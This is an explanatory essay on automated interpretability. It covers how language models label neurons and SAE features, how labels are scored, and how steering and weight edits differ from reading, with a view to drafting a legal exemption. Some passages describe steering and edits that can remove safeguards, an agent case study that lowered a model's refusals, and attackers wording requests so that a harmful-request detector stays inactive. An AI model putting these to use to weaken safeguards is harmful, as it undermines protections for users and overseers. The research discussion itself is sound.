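# Feature labeling, steering and model editing as separate categories in an exemption for automated interpretability

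## Reading a model and changing it

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to produce and test explanations of what goes on inside other AI systems. In a typical case, one language model receives records of when a component of another model is active and writes a short description of that component, such as "mentions of legal contracts". It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computation. Interpretability researchers also change models, either by strengthening or suppressing a component while the model runs or by rewriting a small part of what the model has stored.

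Suppose a law banned AI systems from improving AI systems but exempted automated interpretability. Could an AI system working under that exemption alter another model, or only describe it? The answer depends on whether lawmakers can separate operations that change a model's computation from those that don't.

### What there is to read

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It does this using its weights, a very large collection of stored numbers. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text are its activations, which exist for one run. Changing the weights therefore affects everything the model does afterwards, while changing an activation affects only that run.

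The computation goes through layers. At each token, every layer passes a list of activations to the next layer, and this list is the hidden state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the process as a recursion, which in slightly simplified notation is

a(l) = F(a(l−1); θ)

where a(l) stands for the activations at layer l, F for the calculation that the layer performs, and θ for the weights. There are only two places to interfere, a(l) and θ.

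A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per token. Neurons look like the natural things to describe, but many of them respond to several unrelated subjects. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual explanation: a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the hidden state that they take to stand for concepts. A hidden state of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a feature is a fixed direction on that sheet. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the geometry carries over. (The word "feature" is loose in the literature. Joshi and colleagues count four uses, among them the single neuron and the node in a circuit diagram.)

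The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large list. With h for the hidden state, its two equations, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents them, are

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies the hidden state, h, by a table of learned numbers, W_enc, adds a learned offset, b_enc, and applies a function σ, which typically sets low values to zero. The result, f, has one entry for each feature on the list, and most entries are zero. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's entry in f, then adds the results and another offset, b_dec, to get ĥ, an approximation of the original hidden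 state. h has n numbers and f has m, where m is much larger than n.

Training an SAE means making the quantity

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Joshi and colleagues point out that quite different lists of features can do about equally well by this measure, so a trained SAE supplies one workable description of the hidden states and gives no assurance that it is the only one.

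Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. A researcher can pass a copy of h through the encoder and note which features are active without changing anything in the model. But if the researcher alters an entry in f, decodes the result and puts it back in place of h, the rest of the run changes. Building the SAE does involve training, which might worry a strict drafter, but that training changes only the SAE's weights and leaves those of the model under study as they were.

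### Observing a value and setting it

Statistics has an exact notation for this difference. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) separates questions about seeing from questions about doing. Let A be an activation and Y some behavior of the model.

P(Y | A=a) is the probability of the behavior in those runs where A happens to take the value a.

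P(Y | do(A=a)) is the probability of the behavior when somebody forces A to take the value a, whatever the text.

Reading is any operation that records or describes a model's computation without changing it, and it yields observational quantities. An intervention changes the model's activations or weights and yields interventional quantities.

The two can differ when A and Y have a common cause, called a confounder. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a garden sprinkler, where the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the weather from doing so. In the paper's formalism, switching it on replaces the equation by which the season sets the sprinkler with "sprinkler = on".

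Here is the same structure inside a model, with invented numbers. Half of all requests are dangerous. Activation A is high for 90 percent of dangerous requests and for 10 percent of harmless ones. The model refuses as follows:

| | A low | A high |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless request | 10% | 20% |

Among the runs where A is high, nine in ten involve a dangerous request, so the observed refusal rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Where A is low, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, a difference of 66 percentage points. Forcing A high in every run leaves the mix of requests at half and half, so the refusal rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Forcing A low gives 0.45, so the effect of A is 10 percentage points. The other 56 points of the observed difference arise because dangerous requests are more common when A is high.

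*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) traces the whole discrepancy to the factor P(a | request)/P(a), which weights each kind of request under observation but not under intervention. Here the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for dangerous requests and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for harmless ones. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the limiting case, in which a common cause completely determines both X and Y, and neither affects the other. Observing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves Y at its base rate.

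Joshi and colleagues raise this possibility for refusal in real language models. Activations at one layer may predict refusal accurately only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that causes both the activations and the refusal. Pearl argues that more observational data cannot settle such a question without assumptions about what causes what. Interpretability researchers are better placed than epidemiologists to settle it because they can set the activation and run the model again, but doing so is an intervention.

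This is a problem for anyone who wants to exempt understanding models but forbid changing them. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) notes that researchers use interventions both to understand a model's representations and to control its behavior. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) relies on interventions because a model may never use a pattern that an observer can decode from its activations. If the exemption covered only reading, an AI system could write "this feature is active on requests for legal advice" but could not run the most direct test of "this feature makes the model add a disclaimer".

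Researchers do not always distinguish between such sentences. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings. Their count is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads verbs like "encodes".

They sort methods by whether the system is "manipulated, or only observed". Logging activations only observes the system. So does using a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the hidden state, or having a language model write a label, a short description of a feature. Steering and weight edits manipulate the system. Their scheme also counts changing a prompt as an intervention, which is right for causal inference but probably too broad for a statute, because rewording a question to a chatbot changes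 the model's input but not its weights or its way of computing.

### One vector, two operations

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the arithmetic of reading and steering. Let the hidden state be h = (3, 1) and a feature be the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

To read the feature, multiply matching entries and add:

w · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The score of 2.6 measures how far h extends along w. Computing it leaves the hidden state at (3, 1) and doesn't change the model's output.

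To steer, add a multiple of the same direction to the hidden state while the model runs. With a multiple of 2,

h + 2w = (3, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6)

and reading the new state gives 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4.6. The score has gone up by exactly 2, as it must for a unit direction. The later layers now receive (4.2, 2.6), and everything they compute from it may differ. If someone instead added 2w to a stored offset in the layer that produces h, the same shift would occur on every token of every text from then on. That would be model editing, a small targeted change to the weights.

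The vector w = (0.6, 0.8) works equally well for describing a model and for changing it. The two operations differ only in whether the result goes back into the model. Adding w is guaranteed to raise the score, but the example does not show how later layers would use the result, or whether the model would behave as the label suggests.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) already made this distinction in *Representation Engineering*, dividing their methods into "representation reading" and "representation control". For reading, they recorded hidden states for pairs of texts and extracted the direction v along which the members of a pair differed most. They scored a new text by taking the dot product of its hidden state with v, as above. For control, one of their basic operations was to add v to the hidden state or subtract it. Other versions trained small additional weight matrices that could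 be merged into the model, so "control" covered changes to weights as well as activations.

They tested both reading and control on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they picked the answer to which a model gave the highest probability, three LLaMA-2-Chat models averaged 32.3 percent correct. When they picked the answer with the highest truthfulness reading, without changing the models, the averages ranged from 56.8 to 60.7 percent, depending on which texts they had used to derive v. With control, which did alter the computation, they reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the ordinary score.

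Zou and colleagues cautioned that reading methods show only a correlation, and that a direction that works well for reading may not work well for control. They also argued that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and its behavior is only nudged. That may be true of general capabilities, but under a ban on *improving* AI systems, a gain of 18 points on a benchmark would be hard to dismiss. The reading result is also a problem, because a developer who used the readings to choose answers would have a better product without changing the model. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still presents reading and control as distinct steps.

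### Dual-use methods

A method is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Steering is clearly dual-use. Subtracting 2w in the example above lowers the score from 2.6 to 0.6, and the arithmetic is the same whether w represents rudeness or caution. *Steering by Influence* (2026) acknowledges that the same technique can reduce or induce undesirable behavior. *Steer2Edit* (2026) acknowledges that weight edits can likewise correct unsafe responses or remove safeguards. It also warns that, because these edits are stored in the model, people may pass edited models on without a clear record of where they came from.

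Reading a model is also dual-use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that an attacker who knows which internal circuit detects a harmful request can try to word requests so that the circuit stays inactive. In this case, the description does no harm until somebody writes the request, whereas a steering vector or an edit changes the model's behavior directly. That difference gives some reason to treat the operations separately, but descriptions can still enable harm.

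The survey concludes that dual use is a challenge for responsible deployment but does not justify restricting interpretability research. It argues that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defense. This is a reasonable defense of open research, but it does not address whether an AI system, rather than a person, should apply the changes.

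## How language models write labels for neurons and features

Writing labels is the clearest example of automated interpretability work that reads a model without changing it. The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

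The procedure uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study. The explainer writes a label for one of the subject model's neurons, and the simulator uses the label to predict when that neuron will be active. Here GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

### Explaining, predicting and scoring

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label.

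A label like this may sound right and still be wrong, so the next step is to test it. The simulator gets the label and some excerpts that the explainer was not given, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the real activations.

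A small example shows what earns a high score. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, discusses a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer labels this feature "the word stop". The activations below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | Please | don't | stop | now | The | bus | stop | moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
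| Real activation, a | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation, s | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The real activations average 1 and the predicted ones 2.5, so the score is

r = Σ(a − 1)(s − 2.5) / √(Σ(a − 1)² × Σ(s − 2.5)²) = 60 / √(56 × 150) ≈ 0.65

The label falls short of a perfect score because the simulator made a wrong prediction for the bus stop. Predicting 10 where the real value was 8 doesn't lower the score, because a correlation compares the pattern of the values and ignores their scale. With the more exact label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the simulator would predict 0 for the bus stop, and the label would score 1.

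But if the tester had used only the first four words, both labels would have scored 1. EleutherAI objects to the method because testers tend to choose texts on which the feature is active, and a label that is too broad loses very little of its score on those texts. Adding random texts is of limited help, since few of them contain a near miss like the bus stop.

### What the OpenAI experiment found

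According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons, and add that scores fell in deeper layers and fell steeply for larger subject models.

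Part of the difficulty in labeling came from the neurons themselves. In one experiment, the OpenAI team searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to label than single neurons. They wrote a label for a direction, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. The average score rose to 0.718. The search changed only the direction and did not modify GPT-2 XL.

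The prompt also affected scores, at least for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt followed by its most active words. The average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4.

In the same study, five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them, for neurons that had scored fairly well in the OpenAI experiment. GPT-4's labels from the original prompt averaged 4.37. In the automatic test, its labels for neurons of this kind averaged only 0.23. The simulator in that test was a GPT-3.5 model and may have been too weak. Still, people seem to find some labels convincing even when they are of little use for predicting the neuron's activity.

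OpenAI acknowledged that the labels describe how a neuron responds to the input text, not how it affects the rest of the computation. In the announcement's example, a neuron that is active on periods might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital, or it might count sentences. The label would be "periods" in both cases, and the score would be the same. In the notation of the previous section, the score measures how A depends on the text, not the effect of A, which is P(Y | do(A=a)). The team did try a score that involved overwriting activations, but it took a lot of compute and they mostly relied on the correlation.

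The announcement lists other limits. A label describes only a correlation between the text and the neuron's activity, so a label that scores well can still fail on unusual texts. Some neurons respond to many things at once, and some may represent concepts that people have no word for.

### Labels by the million

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) eased the first of these problems but created a problem of scale, because a single SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline, using an open model to write the labels.

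In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed that pipeline further. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and their SAEs. They then used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer to label each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the words that activated the feature marked. Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features.

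The explainer cannot label a feature that is never active in the sample, because it has no examples to draw on. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15 percent per layer were never active. The figure dropped to 5 percent with longer stretches of text, so some features had seemed inactive only because the texts were cut short.

Once labels cost almost nothing to write, testing them becomes the main expense. Paulo and colleagues would test whether a label for an SAE feature distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They argue that predicting exact activations is the wrong test because a typical feature is inactive on nearly all text. In detection scoring, a judge model reads the label and picks out the excerpts on which the feature should be active. Fuzzing marks some words in each excerpt, and the judge decides whether those are the words that should activate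 the feature. In embedding scoring, a small model converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers, and the label scores well if its list is closer to those of the activating excerpts than to those of the others.

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

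The costs assume 100 excerpts per feature and, for the top three rows, Llama 70B as the judge. Fuzzing agreed with people better than simulation did at less than a fifth of the price, although the ratings covered only 81 labels. A further score, surprisal, measures whether the label helps a language model predict the activating texts, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.34. All of these scores leave the subject model as it was. (Paulo and colleagues also propose one that intervenes on the feature.)

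One study used more than 500 features to find out what makes a good label. When the explainer model saw only the texts with the highest activations, it wrote short, specific labels that failed on texts with weaker activations. When it saw texts from the whole range, its labels covered more of them but could become too vague to mean much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer, did not do much better than Llama 70B, and both wrote labels about as good as a person's. SAE features got much higher scores than neurons.

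The most persistent fault in automatic labels seems to be vagueness. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that they tend to be too broad and to fail to capture features with several meanings. EleutherAI tested 300 labels by asking a language model to write new sentences that fitted them. For a significant share of the labels, the new sentences did not activate the feature. The test cannot show whether the label left out something essential or the model wrote sentences that did not fit the label.

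The earlier objection about downstream effects also applied to EleutherAI's labels. One feature was active on a jumble of prepositions and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no pattern in them. The researchers then multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the weights that convert a language model's last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The tokens whose scores rose most were words like "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer revised its label accordingly. This calculation needs only the stored weights, so it still counts as reading the model. It hints at the feature's effect but ignores how the layers in between change the direction.

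### Agents that test labels and look for features

A label written in one pass is a guess that a careful researcher would test and revise. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this work with agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and run code. For each feature, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate it if the current label is right and 12 similar texts that should not. It then runs the texts through the subject model and checks the activations. The system ranks competing labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and the agent uses the weakest results to decide what to revise.

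The first label for one feature in a Gemma 2 model was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and didn't mention that the texts were in French. The revised label was about informal French in technology and troubleshooting. For another feature, several quite different labels did about equally well, including one about code and equations and another about medical research, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

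Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each first label with the revisions, and counted how often a revision ranked first:

| Model running the agent | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

They take this as a consistent improvement, but a single first label was competing with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would give, and GPT-4o mini's first labels came first more often than chance would predict. The French example suggests that revision can repair a bad label, but the counts don't show that it usually makes labels better.

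The other half of the system searches for features to label. A user supplies groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and the system looks for features whose activations differ clearly between the groups. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2 and 4 percent of them. The remaining features were more active on matching prompts than on random ones for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content. The search is useful because nobody can read a hundred thousand labels to find the few relevant to a question.

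In the work described so far, the agent only chooses input texts and records what happens. It also has a steering test, which it does not use to rank labels unless asked. In a case study on safety, the agent found a feature connected with hazardous content and then intervened on the corresponding direction. The model became less likely to refuse a safety-sensitive prompt but still refused an unrelated illicit request. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as a demonstration of auditing and withhold the details. This is only one case, but it shows that the same agent can go from finding a feature to changing the model's behavior with the tools it already has. An exemption for labeling therefore could not simply approve such a system by name.

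### Explainers that work from the direction

All these methods infer a label from texts. A newer approach gives the explainer the feature's direction and trains it to describe that direction.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model. Their training examples were features of its SAEs, paired with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. The explainer receives the direction in the place where it would normally receive a word of its prompt, along with a question about what activates it. They tested the results on 1,550 features that the explainers had not met in training. A judge model rated how close each new label came to the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator scored the labels in the usual way. Both scores are on a scale where 100 is perfect:

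| Source of the label | Closeness to Neuronpedia label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43.3 |

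The trained explainers did more than copy labels from similar features. Llama 3.1 8B's labels scored slightly higher in simulation than the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the Neuronpedia labels. Llama also needed little data, reaching 71 percent of its final closeness score with 0.8 percent of the training features. Qwen3 8B, a model from another family, reached 35 percent of its own final score with the same share.

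Li and colleagues' table supports a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that models have privileged access to their own computations. An explainer seems to do better when it represents things in a similar way to its subject, as the researchers themselves suggest, and a model is most similar to itself. Llama 3 8B did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B, although they are different models. The 70B model reached its score only after the researchers trained a small layer to translate between the two models' hidden states. Without that layer, it scored 63.9.

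To address the question that labels leave open, they also trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its own output would change if some of its activations were replaced with activations from another text. It was exactly right in 64 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5 percent for Qwen3 8B without this training. A model trained this way can predict effects without a new intervention each time. But the researchers had to run many real interventions to create the training examples, so an exemption for reading alone would not have let an AI system build it.

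Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use a similar idea with Google's Gemma 3 models. They give the explainer a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and at one layer they add the feature's decoder direction to its hidden states:

h′ = h + αnv

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the hidden states at that point, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. They then train the later layers to produce the right label. The arithmetic is the same as for steering in the two-dimensional example, but the addition takes place inside the explainer, to specify which feature it should describe. A statute that banned "adding a direction to a model's hidden state" without specifying which model or what purpose would ban this way of writing labels.

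Meng and colleagues trained explainer models on 12,000 to 48,000 pairs of features and labels, then used a judge model to measure how often the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. Labels from the best explainer, built from Gemma 3 27B, agreed for 52.3 percent of 1,000 features that met the same quality standard as the training data, and for 56.1 percent of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement was 80.5 percent for another 200 features, which come early in the SAE's list and get priority in the SAE's training. Without training as an explainer, the same model produced labels that agreed in 1 to 3 percent of cases. Agreement was much lower for smaller explainers and for explainers of features in late layers. The best explainer also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, which was not used in its training, with agreement between 56.5 and 65.9 percent.

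In some cases the new label was better than the reference. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the word with the highest activation was always "forever", which was the explainer's label. When the researchers added the direction for enthusiasm to the direction for coffee, the explainer wrote "love of coffee".

Meng and colleagues argue that labels inferred from activating texts are superficial, and that working from the direction avoids this. I am only partly convinced, because their explainer was trained on labels that other models had inferred from activating texts, and its main score measures agreement with more such labels. They acknowledge that the score does not show whether a label is correct, and that the explainer may have inherited errors. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* offers some independent support for the general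 idea, since its explainer was trained on whole hidden states but could also label SAE directions that it had probably never seen in training.

### What labeling leaves behind

Labeling does not change the subject model's weights or how it responds to any prompt. It produces text: labels, scores and, from the agents, a log of each test. Meng and colleagues point out that such text can help people audit a model and also manipulate it more precisely.

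The newest methods also produce a trained explainer. THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, the public release of Meng and colleagues' best explainer, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. Li and colleagues' explainer began as a copy of the model it describes. They trained only the copy, which became a different model, much better at one task. If an AI system had done that training, it would have improved an AI system in the ordinary sense, even though the model under study stayed the same. The older pipeline does not raise this difficulty, because neither Bills and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues trained their explainers further.

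## How labels are tested, with and without changing the model

A label such as "years" can mean that a neuron is active when the text mentions a year, or that the model uses the neuron to work out answers about years. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) built a test for each meaning and applied both to the labels that the OpenAI team had produced for GPT-2 XL. Only the second test intervenes in the model's processing.

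### Is the neuron active on what the label describes?

The observational test asks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. Write a(q) for the neuron's highest activation on a text q, and S for the set of texts that fit the label. The label passes if, for every test text,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S

S is infinite, since the label "years between 2000 and 2003" fits "the year before 2002" as well as "2001". Testers therefore use a finite sample. Suppose they try "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "pizza" and "$5.75", and the neuron is active on "2000", "2001" and "pizza". Two of the four years activate it, so the label's precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Two of the three activating texts are years, so its recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.57 here and would be 1 for a perfect label.

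Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI experiment, the top 0.6 percent. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. In a manual check, over 95 percent of these sentences were valid. To find what the labels had missed, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fitted the label.

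Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. About a third of the texts that fitted a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the activating texts did not fit the label. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence with "Wednesday" but not in one with "Thursday". The neuron labeled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta, and also to a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

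Such labels could score above 0.8 because the original score used five excerpts with the highest activations and five chosen at random, and random texts, as EleutherAI objected, seldom contain a near miss. If a label wrongly includes "2001" and one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that the five random excerpts expose the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The observational test involves searching for "2001". Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, so this shows that the original score can't rank the labels at the top, but not that it is useless over its whole range.

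Vague wording makes some labels hard to test. More than 30 percent of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. A tester has to decide before counting errors, and the error rate depends on that decision. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be better than English for writing explanations.

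### Does the output change as the label implies?

A neuron could pass the observational test perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues swap the neuron's activation between two runs. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with Y + 1. The model must already do this task perfectly, so that arithmetic errors can't explain a failed swap.

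The tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, z. The tester then runs it on "The year after 2023 is", but sets the neuron to z while the model computes everything else as usual. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the output should now be 2001. If the output is still 2024, the neuron may well respond to years, but this task doesn't depend on it. With b for the 2023 prompt and s for the 2000 prompt, the prediction is

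output(b, with a set to z) = output(s)

This swap is the do-operation from the first section, do(A = z), where z must be the neuron's actual value on another text. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the predicted output.

The tasks in the experiment included converting miles to kilometers, comparing numbers, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They covered concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the labels, or 27 percent. Because a single neuron may carry very little information, Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons. They chose the groups by how well GPT-4's labels for the concept had scored, at random, or by activation. The activation method chose neurons whose activation was high on words for the concept and low on the other words in the test prompts.

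On most tasks, the groups chosen by label had about as much effect as the random groups. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than selection by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the best-matching activations, which is hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The researchers found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted.

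A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the neuron might matter in some task that nobody tried. The choice to label single neurons may also be more to blame than GPT-4's labels. Still, someone who used these labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random. The result is now mostly of historical interest, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending their figures to other architectures.

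Selecting neurons by activation still matters for an exemption because it involves only observation, and it found the neurons with large effects, though it had some advantage from using the same prompts as the test. Observing a model can therefore give a good guess about causes. But the swaps were needed to show that this guess was right and that the guess based on GPT-4's labels was mostly wrong.

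### Labels for what a feature does to the output

A label based on activating texts may describe only half of what a feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tried two ways of labeling the other half.

Vocabulary projection only reads the stored weights. It is close to the calculation that EleutherAI used for its "she" and "her" feature, but it first rescales the feature's direction, v, as the model's last layer would:

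w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The weights W_U produce the next-token scores, w. The explainer model, GPT-4o mini, writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The token change method intervenes on the model. The researchers first ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recorded the score of every possible next token. They then ran the prompts again with the feature clamped, meaning its activation was held at a chosen value. The explainer received the 20 tokens whose scores rose most on average and the 20 whose scores fell most.

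Both methods take little computation. The researchers estimate that labeling all the features in one part of Gemma 2 2B from activating texts takes over a hundred times as much as either. The methods can also help with features that never seem to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the two methods. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from hidden states but only 9 percent of those from the MLP, a block of neurons inside each layer.

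Each label was tested twice. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. It fails if the feature stays at zero on all ten, so scores can fall well below 50 percent.

In the output test, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think that" for up to 25 tokens while the researchers clamp the feature at four different values. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. Gemini then reads the label and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The clamping has to be strong enough to affect the text noticeably but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent, so the researchers fix how far it may move the model's next-token probabilities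 from their normal values.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, for SAE features from hidden states and from MLPs:

| Material for the label | Gemma 2 2B, hidden state: input | output | Gemma 2 2B, MLP: input | output | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
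| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| Activating texts and vocabulary projection | 66.9 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 38.6 | 62.1 | 45.8 |
| All three, in one label | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| All three labels, joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 |

The margins of error are around two or three points. Labels from activating texts predicted inputs better than any other single kind, but for Gemma's MLP features they passed the output test barely more often than a guess would. Labels from token change did better than them on outputs in all three cases, although the two were nearly level for GPT-2 small's hidden-state features.

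The combinations did best because the two kinds of label often describe different things. One feature was active on sentences about competition in finance and business, and it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither label alone describes the feature, which seems to promote the idea of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers compared input labels, which came from activating texts, with output labels, which came from vocabulary projection, for a sample of 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged that the two labels were similar in 41 cases, described complementary aspects of the feature in 23, and had no clear relation in 13. In the other 23, they judged the output label to be a more general version of the input label.

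Giving GPT-4o mini all the raw material and asking for one label worked better on inputs, while joining the finished labels worked better on outputs. Combining didn't always help. For GPT-2 small's MLP features, vocabulary projection alone did slightly better on outputs than either combination of all three methods, though the difference was within the margin of error. Six graduate students who rated labels for 100 features also ranked the combined labels first on both counts.

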